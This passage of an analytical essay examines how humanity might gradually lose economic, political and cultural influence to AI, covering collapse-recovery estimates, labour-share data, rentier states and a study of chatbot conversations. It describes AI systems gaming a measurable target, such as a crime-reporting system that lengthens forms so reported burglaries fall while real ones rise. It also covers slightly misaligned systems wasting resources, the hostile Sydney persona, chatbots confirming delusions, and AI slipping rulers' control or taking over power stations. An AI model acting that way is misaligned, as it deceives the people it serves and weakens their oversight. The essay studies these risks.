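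| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. The population could in principle recover from as few as 100 to 1,000 people. She notes that some ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

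In the mildest case, she expects food stocks and other supplies to last the survivors between one and ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm. Learning might be hard, though. In the nineteenth century, more than a hundred well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit knew how to live. But Rodriguez points out that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she thinks more than 50 million of them would very likely have what they needed to carry on.

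The survivors would also be scattered. Suppose eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in eight groups of a million, the chance is 0.99⁸, or 92%, though a 99% chance of dying out is much harder to believe for a group that large.

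Rodriguez acknowledges that it matters a great deal whether the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a disease that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. Past survival is much more reassuring about the first kind of event than the second.

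Survivors might also live on for thousands of years without rebuilding an industrial civilisation. Rodriguez examines this in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, a draft from 2019 and 2020 that she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She assumes that people fall back to hunting and gathering. Farming began separately in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects it would begin again. The industrial revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about how much luck it took. People repeating it would have fewer accessible natural resources, but they could learn from books, tools and abandoned machines.

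Rodriguez's more optimistic estimate is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic one is 1,000 to 33,000 years. She puts the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%, assuming that people recover unless a natural disaster wipes out humanity first, and that the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 870,000 each year. This leaves out wars and engineered diseases, as well as the possibility that people survive but never industrialise again. Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. A society that did recover could also build the same dangerous technologies and collapse again.

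Kasirzadeh's blackout would probably leave far more people alive at first than any of Rodriguez's catastrophes. But if machines had done the farming for a century before the collapse, few subsistence farmers might be left to teach everyone else. Rodriguez also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe. For a collapse to be permanent, something would have to keep people from rebuilding for thousands of years. AI systems could perhaps do that by continuing to occupy farmland or take over power stations, but only if they could keep running without the grid and the people who had maintained it.

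## Losing economic influence when human work is no longer needed

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose control because the systems they rely on stop working. Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that keep working but no longer need people. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
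2. People influence these systems in two ways. They do it deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems depend on their labour and thinking.
3. If the systems depended less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
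5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one can mean losing influence over others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend some of the money on lobbying.
6. If people lost influence over several systems at once, they could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues apply these claims to the economy, culture and the state. The economic case is the easiest to put into numbers.

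### From lost wages to lost influence

About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap because much of what consumers spend is money they earned at work. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which is easy to buy in rich countries because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas do the necessary work. They do it mostly for their own benefit, so coffee drinkers are served well without anyone having to care about them. The customers can afford the coffee because they are paid for their own work.

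If firms replace most of their staff with AI, the money that used to pay wages will go to whoever owns the AI systems. Former workers will have less to spend, so firms will earn less by making what they want and more by making what others want. AI systems may also take over many decisions about hiring, investment and which products to show to customers. At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that builds vast computing centres for purposes no human cares about, while GDP keeps rising.

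People would also lose ways to deliberately influence firms. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that can operate without its workers, and a boycott matters less if the customers have little money. An industry so harmful that few people would agree to work in it could use AI instead.

Earlier machines did not have this effect, although they replaced a great deal of human work. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, explain the reason with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when hammers become plentiful, each one loses value and the hands gain value. Economists measure how easily capital, such as machines, can replace labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with K units of capital and L units of labour,

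capital income ÷ labour income = a × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where a is a constant. Suppose that capital receives 40% of all income and labour 60%. If σ is 0.5, doubling the capital per worker reduces capital's share to 25%. If σ is 2, the same doubling raises it to about 49%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 87%.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which strongly suggests that capital has not easily replaced labour, at least in the United States. They expect advanced AI and robots to change that. Until then, AI could even increase labour's share, because anything that still needed a person would become very valuable. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence that the process had not begun.

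Labour's share could also fall a long way without reaching zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies to Trammell and Patel that it would reach zero only under one of two extreme conditions: machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps growing forever. People keep investing only while the return covers the wear and ageing of the machines, plus perhaps 3–5% a year to compensate them for waiting. Fast progress in AI raises the return they need because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. Workers left with 30% would be in a much weaker position than they are now, but employers would still need them, and the mechanism described in this section requires that employers no longer do.

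### Four pressures to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over work to AI even if many people dislike the result, partly because of competition. For example, a retailer whose managers review every order may lose customers to a rival whose software orders stock instantly.

AI is also easy to copy. Training an accountant takes years, but a firm with one good AI accountant can run a thousand copies of it day and night for the price of the computing power.

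Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions for human workers, but few comparable rules apply to AI. This makes human workers relatively expensive, so a firm might save money by using AI even where it does the job no better than a person.

The last pressure begins before AI can do the job, because expecting automation can help bring it about. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend years learning Japanese, and an agency that expects the same has little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of translators gives clients another reason to use AI.

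### Relative and absolute disempowerment

As an example of relative disempowerment, imagine a retired teacher who receives a yearly payment from taxes on AI profits. She lives in a better house than her salary ever paid for, but AI systems decide what nearly every factory makes, and people like her account for too little of the spending to affect those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that strong growth could hide this loss of influence, which they still regard as enormous because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own ends.

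Absolute disempowerment could happen even in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining the infrastructure that people depend on. A family could have unlimited films and AI companions but be unable to heat its home because a nearby computing centre pays more for the electricity.

### Who would own the machines?

The four pressures explain why firms would use AI, but not why AI would own anything. A firm that replaced its entire staff with AI could still pay its profits to human shareholders. Tom Davidson bases his main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* on this point. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and other assets. If AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to human owners.

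Even if AI systems could earn and keep money, Davidson thinks competition might keep their wages very low. Anyone could create another AI worker by buying more chips, so AI workers might undercut one another until their pay barely covered the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson concludes that a small number of people would end up with most of the wealth and that humanity as a whole would not lose control of it.

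Trammell and Patel estimate that if all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For income in the United States it is 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Wealth in the United States is more unequal than income, with a coefficient of 0.75, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth once their debts are counted.

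But Trammell and Patel write about inequality among people, and they assume that people own the capital. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions that assumption for a world where AI systems and robots multiply without limit. The assumption matters a great deal to the claim about extinction, because if a few thousand people still directed the economy, they would presumably keep themselves alive, though everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

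Kulveit replies to Davidson that property and taxes both rely on a state to enforce them. This is already true, but wages give people something to fall back on. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them may have no other way to buy food. Kulveit also doubts that income collected in people's names would give them real control. Britain's tax authority still formally works for the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends the money. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so they are a poor example of losing power without open conflict.

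### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that owners can lose influence even when nobody takes their property. He compares humanity's position to that of landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics at a time when new industries needed enormous investment, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players or irrelevant.

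Millidge argues that aristocrats lost ground to industrialists partly because factories and railways grew in value far faster than farmland, so industrialists who had started with a small loan could overtake old families. An aristocrat could in theory have bought a share of every new business, but most of the growth came from firms that were hard to identify in advance. Investors have the same problem today, and most people cannot easily invest in private firms, which Trammell and Patel report hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

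Landowners also knew less about the new businesses than the people running them. They could charge tenant farmers nearly all of the surplus as rent because they could predict what a field would yield. They didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory owner kept much of the profit. Millidge expects human investors to understand AI businesses just as poorly. Managers already have more control over most companies than shareholders do, and he thinks AI managers would have even more. People might therefore lose control of companies long before they lost ownership.

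He also calculates that if owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds and 37% after 100. Millidge thinks the real loss is probably more than half in each round, which would leave them with less than 1% of their original share after seven. These figures hold only if the newcomers keep the returns on what they already own. If people received 99% of all new wealth in every round, including the wealth produced by AI-owned capital, their share would never fall below 99%.

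One reader of the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. This is compatible with Millidge's argument, since he expects people to grow richer while their share shrinks. A stronger objection from readers was that industrialists worked for themselves, while a well-aligned AI system would work for its owner. If aristocrats had owned 60% of the capital, and 60% of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, they would probably have kept most of their share.

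Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build AI systems that work for themselves. He thinks they are more likely to result from mistakes, hostile people or firms slowly allowing AI more autonomy. He and Davidson therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly on whether AI systems that do not serve their owners would ever control much wealth.

Davidson describes one way this could happen without any AI seeking power. Suppose hundreds of companies sell slightly misaligned systems that are very profitable to use. People who hand over more control to these systems get ahead of those who refuse, and accept that the systems will spend some resources on worthless aims of their own. Their share of human wealth grows, even as humans' share of all wealth shrinks. Davidson finds this more convincing than he expected, but less worrying than AI that seeks power.

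### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Suppose that people own 90 units of wealth and that AI systems beyond any person's control own 10. Human-owned wealth grows by 5% a year and the rest of the economy by 15%. After t years, the human share is

90 × 1.05ᵗ ÷ (90 × 1.05ᵗ + 10 × 1.15ᵗ)

The last column of the table shows what would happen if a government took half of the yearly growth in AI-owned wealth and gave it to people, who saved all of it.

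| Years from the start | Human-owned wealth | AI-owned wealth | Human share | Human share with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 40 | 78% | 89% |
| 30 | 389 | 662 | 37% | 86% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 10,837 | 9% | 83% |

Without the tax, people are more than eleven times as rich after fifty years, but they lose their majority share of wealth after about 24. Starting with 99% of the wealth instead of 90% would delay that loss by only about 26 years.

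This disempowerment might be relative or absolute, depending on prices. Total wealth grows about 119-fold in fifty years. If land prices rose at the same rate, people could afford only about a tenth as much land as at the start. If food prices then followed land prices, many people might go hungry even though their wealth had grown. If food and energy stayed cheap, they would live comfortably but have little economic influence.

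The whole result comes from the gap between 5% and 15%. If both kinds of wealth grew at 5%, the human share would stay at 90%. People's wealth might grow more slowly because they make worse investments, as Millidge expects, or because they earn the same 15% as the AI systems but spend two-thirds of it while the AI systems reinvest everything. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that when nearly all income comes from capital, the families that save the most eventually own almost everything. Davidson would reply that people can have AI invest for them, and that AI workers paid only their running costs cannot save.

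The tax has a large effect because it both slows the growth of AI-owned wealth and adds to human-owned wealth. The human share would never fall below 75%. If people spent the money instead of saving it, their share would be about 74% after fifty years and would keep falling.

Collecting such a tax could be difficult. Trammell and Patel expect owners to move their investments to whichever country taxes them least. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this would take no more than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need international agreement. In one respect it would be easier than taxing people today, because governments would no longer have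 to worry about discouraging work.

Albrecht warns that taxing capital while employers still need workers would lower wages, because workers would have fewer machines to work with and so produce less. A government might have good reason to wait, but the owners of capital could meanwhile become powerful enough to block the tax. Governments that no longer depended on their citizens' work might also have less reason to impose it.

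### Jobs and wages in 2026

Workers in American business received 52.8% of output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This figure excludes farming and government, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses another official measure, workers' share of gross domestic income, by which 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half.

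Most of the decline happened before modern AI. The business measure peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco says that the recent gains in productivity also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

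These figures cast doubt on the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share has been remarkably stable for over a century. They also show that the share can fall by 13 percentage points while firms continue to produce mainly for people. At the average pace since 1960, the share would take more than 250 years to reach zero, although AI could make it fall much faster.

Signs of AI's influence are clearer in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying off workers. High interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

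Young workers may be the most affected. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3–8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This could be an early case of firms investing less in human skills. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that a Stanford study also found weaker employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, though the researchers do not claim that AI caused it. The article also cites a Yale assessment that found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States.

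Call centres are a useful test because AI can already do much of their work. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimated that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into the better-paid technical and customer roles that were still growing.

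The Philippine industry reports the opposite trend. Its contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. The industry's own association credits AI with helping (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) also describes growth in overseas call centres. Both trends could be real if companies are moving work from rich countries to the Philippines while employing fewer people overall. The Philippine figures also include other outsourced services, and hiring might have been stronger without AI.

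Even if AI caused the whole decline in call centres, losing 5.3% of the jobs in one occupation would be a very small step towards humans losing their economic influence. AI would also have to replace people in nearly all other kinds of work, including the jobs that former call-centre workers now take. Humans would then have to lose their income and their control over decisions. The companies that replace call-centre staff still have human shareholders and sell mostly to human customers.

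Davidson and Kulveit both expect the labour share to fall, so a fall would not settle the dispute over ownership. It would be more informative to know how much wealth is controlled by AI systems that no person can overrule, and how much of the economy's output serves no human customer at any stage, but figures on wages and jobs don't measure either.

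## Losing influence over governments and culture

People who live on dividends or public payments instead of wages need a government that protects their property and keeps paying them. Governments have usually had a selfish reason to look after people, because no ruler could run a country without their help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that reason, even in a country that still holds regular elections.

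### Why states have needed their citizens

Most governments rely heavily on taxes on income and spending. Healthy, educated workers pay more tax, so even a ruler who doesn't care about children gains by building schools. Governments also need people to fight for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people partly because they depended on them for taxes, labour and military service.

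Officials and soldiers also use their own judgement. A clerk can accept a form that arrives a day late, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include his cousins. A ruler who mistreats soldiers' families risks a coup. Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without anyone forcing them to, and the police could not cope if millions of them stopped at once.

AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Drones could replace soldiers, and software could replace clerks, removing people who might refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Surveillance systems could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. AI might also draft laws so complicated that nobody could challenge them without an AI's help.

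Governments would often have good reasons for these changes. Software can decide a benefit claim overnight and doesn't take bribes. A country that requires officers to approve every drone strike may lose a war to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues think crime and petty corruption might well fall in such a state, so citizens could welcome the change even as they lost the means to resist their government.

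Pensioners are a problem for this argument. They do little paid work and no military service, but governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. People who had lost their jobs to AI would also have votes. Kulveit and colleagues imply that votes have counted because people could enforce them. A government that cancelled an election had to fear strikes, unpaid taxes and mutinous soldiers. Nobody knows whether elections would survive without that fear, because no state has ever managed without its people, though countries that depend on oil revenue come closest.

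### Evidence from oil-rich states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on payments from abroad, most often for oil. Oil production needs few workers, and a government with enough oil money can collect almost no tax from its citizens. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, scholars in the 1980s summed up the expected result as "no representation without taxation".

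In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its reliance on oil exports five years earlier. He allowed for other influences, including average income, Islam and the state's previous score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. This difference fits the theory, because farming employs far more people and usually leaves less of the money with the government.

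Oil seemed to harm democracy less in rich countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000. He also found that governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so taxation may explain part of it but probably not most. Oil money can also pay for patronage and larger security forces.

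Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, so differences in democracy between them may have other causes. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for each country's fixed characteristics. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) raised the same objection and, using data going back to 1800, found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Among the 53 resource-reliant countries it examined individually, democracy and resource income moved in opposite directions in eight, moved together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26.

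Ross then reanalysed their data with Jørgen Andersen in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They agree that oil had no clear effect before the 1970s, but they find a strong one from about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. Ranjit Lall, who used statistical methods to fill in missing data, also found an effect only since the nationalisations.

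Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association that varies considerably between regions and institutions. Smith and Waldner argue that any harm to democracy is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped establish some democracies elsewhere. Indonesia and Mexico both became democratic while they were major oil producers.

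Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tests the link between taxes and political demands more directly, using a property tax campaign randomly assigned to some of 356 neighbourhoods in a large Congolese city. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid the tax from 0.1% to 11.6%, and raised political participation, such as going to town hall meetings, by about five percentage points, or 31%. People seem to ask for more of a say when a government tries to tax them, but this doesn't mean that people who already have a say would stop wanting it if their taxes ended.

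Andersen and Ross mention in passing that other studies suggest oil income helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. This may be their most important point for AI. If AI income worked the same way, it would entrench existing dictators without doing much harm to elections in democracies such as Norway. But oil income only replaces taxes, and every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI might replace them too, so the evidence from oil could understate its effect.

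### Ideas that don't need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of beliefs and habits that compete for people to copy them. Harmful ideas have often spread and caused a great deal of suffering, but an idea that ruined its believers eventually ran short of them. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep recruiting or disappear, and a society that follows a disastrous ideology tends to lose out to its neighbours.

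AI systems could remove the limit, because they can write, recommend and learn from texts. An ideology hostile to people could in principle keep spreading among AI systems while its human followers died out. AI could also speed up the competition by trying thousands of versions of a message, which would leave people less time to learn to distrust it. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

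A small example of an idea spreading partly through machines is Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the copying, though, and companies now usually train their models not to behave this way.

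Human culture might even flourish as its influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce remarkable work with modern tools but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AI produced every film and news story, it would have to produce what people were willing to pay for, and people have a strong instinct to stay alive. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were doing well. Davidson admits that this might not be enough, and that cultures could become very hostile to humans if they had already lost their wealth and legal protection.

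The reply works best for harms that are easy to see. When someone loses all their savings to a fraud, their neighbours can learn from it. The reply works less well when people slowly become worse at making up their own minds, because they may seem fine and be happy with the AI they use.

### Handing judgement to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, or that their judgements and actions do not reflect their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

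Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which chatbots confirmed delusions, passed moral judgement on users' partners, or made personal decisions for users. One user asked whether to shower or eat first. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, and the chatbot supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending.

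| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had actually taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% |

These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

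Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Newer models, a change in who was leaving ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot may have contributed, but the researchers could not separate these explanations.

The ratings pose a problem for Davidson's reply. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did so less often than average when they regretted something they had done on the chatbot's advice, such as sending a message it had written, but more often than average when they had come to believe something false. Customers apparently do punish harms they notice, but they can also reward a chatbot that has harmed them without their noticing.

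An AI model graded the conversations, and in a test more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The study covers only one company's chatbot and assesses each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

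The study also measures something much more personal than influence over a government. Someone who lets Claude write every message to a boyfriend may still vote as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest that personal reliance on AI could weaken human influence over society through work. If people who rely on AI assistants get more done than people who don't, they may take over influential jobs, and the assistants' values may gradually replace their own in what they produce.

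Institutions can hand over judgement too, and they can do it in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions in advance, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

This is a sensible way to find common faults. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, there would be about a 92% chance that the first 500 included at least one. If one in 5,000 were harmful, the chance would be only about 10%, and a weekly sample could miss the fault for a long time. A badly chosen acne cream is unlikely to do much harm, and the state could end the scheme. But a government could hand over authority for far more serious decisions in the same way, justifying each step by the good results of the last.

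Davidson thinks that if an AI system were more competent than people and shared their aims, refusing to hand over decisions to it could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that good results at each step of the handover do not show whether people could take the authority back later.

### How redistribution can create dependence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to protect another can move the problem somewhere else. Their main example is having the government share out the profits from AI.

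Suppose a government raises 100 units of money a year, 80 of them from taxes on workers' pay and spending. If the workers went on strike or refused to pay, it would lose most of its income. AI then replaces the workers. The government taxes the AI companies instead, raises 200, and pays 120 of it to its citizens, who are as well off as before. But they no longer have work or taxes to withhold. The government would lose no income if they protested, and it would have another 120 to spend if it stopped paying them.

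If the AI companies still sold mainly to households, the government would lose some revenue by stopping the payments. That would give citizens some protection, but less as the companies sold more to one another and to the state. Andersen and Ross's findings suggest that oil wealth started obstructing democracy when governments began to collect it themselves, and a government would likewise have to collect AI profits before it could share them out.

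Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content has to decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct power over the government also gives more power to whoever influences the voters. AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

These connections can also work in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues describe them as neutral towards human values, so a government that still answers to its voters could use the same powers to restrain companies and keep people in important jobs. The connections explain why a loss of influence in one place would tend to spread, but not why it would start. For that, Kulveit and colleagues also claim that companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to involve people less. Public hostility to AI discourages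 them from doing so.

### Rule by a few people

Most of these mechanisms take power from ordinary citizens, and Davidson's main objection is that this power would go to other people. A president with an army of obedient drones wouldn't need voters but would still control the drones. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the biggest AI companies would lose power as well, unless their AI systems were misaligned.

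These leaders would badly want to know whether they were about to lose control, and they could ask a truthful AI system. There would be few enough of them to reach an agreement, and each would have a reason to keep it because they would deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

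Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. A leader who signs whatever an AI adviser recommends has only formal power. This reply is weak if the adviser is truthful and pursues the leader's goals, but strong if it is even slightly misaligned and the leader cannot tell.

Davidson also gives the fullest argument against his own objection. It builds on his scenario of slightly misaligned AI systems that waste some resources but still give their users an advantage. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies across several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting the leading companies' systems for customers. People who benefit from the systems come to believe whatever makes the waste seem acceptable. They may decide that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's, or that events 20 years away don't matter.

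Most customers in this scenario prefer AI systems that play down the danger, so companies sell them. People who see the danger tend to use AI less and fall behind, or they use it and gradually change their minds. Davidson deliberately leaves out any stage in which a small elite holds all the power, because he thinks such an elite could save itself. Humanity as a whole may therefore be more likely to lose control if its shrinking power stays widely spread. The scenario also depends on the slight misalignment lasting, even though people would have many years and very capable AI systems to correct it.

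If a few people did keep control, they and their successors would have to hold on to it. Suppose the rulers in each generation have a 5% chance of losing control to the AI systems they depend on. Over ten generations, the chance of this happening at least once is about 40%. The 5% is invented, and the rulers might well get better at holding on to power. But by then they would have no human officials or soldiers to turn to if the AI systems stopped following orders.

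## Whether mild misalignment would last or be corrected

The slightly misaligned systems in Davidson's scenario are faulty enough to do lasting damage, but not so faulty that they seize power or their owners switch them off. This combination is unusual, and to cause slow harm, the systems would have to stay that way for decades, through many software replacements, while people looked for ways to improve them.

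### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* gives the best-known account of how such systems might arise. Christiano argues that because training needs a score, AI helps people much more with goals they can measure than with goals they can't. For example, a website can count how many people click on an article, but not how many come away better informed.

One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reported crime and actual crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police figures show 600. The police chief tries a dozen ideas. The most effective is better street lighting, which cuts burglaries to 800 and the reported figure to 480. The chief then hands the problem to an AI system, which tests thousands of small changes and keeps whatever lowers the reported figure. One change that works is a longer reporting form,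 which many victims give up on. The reporting rate drops to 20%, and the police investigate less. Burglaries rise to 1,200, which is 20% more than at the start, but the reported figure falls to 240, which is 60% less.

This system does not seek power and would not resist correction. If residents complained, the city could shorten the form and judge the system by a survey of how safe people feel. The system might then find that cheerful text messages improve the survey answers more cheaply than new locks do. Each correction removes a fault that somebody noticed, so the remaining faults tend to be hard to notice.

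The fault may also stay mild only while the system is weak. A much more capable system optimizing the same figure could intimidate victims or take over the newspapers that interview them. No obvious line separates harmless ways to raise a score from dangerous ones.

Christiano's story ends with humanity spreading through the stars, an ending he has since called misleading. He said the period in which people could still change course might look brief to an onlooker. He also thought it more likely than not that people would align AI well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

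### Two basins

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that an intermediate level of misalignment may not last. While people were slowly losing influence, they would have years to put millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. A million such systems would do 100 million years of thinking every year, although they would duplicate much of it and still have to wait for experimental results.

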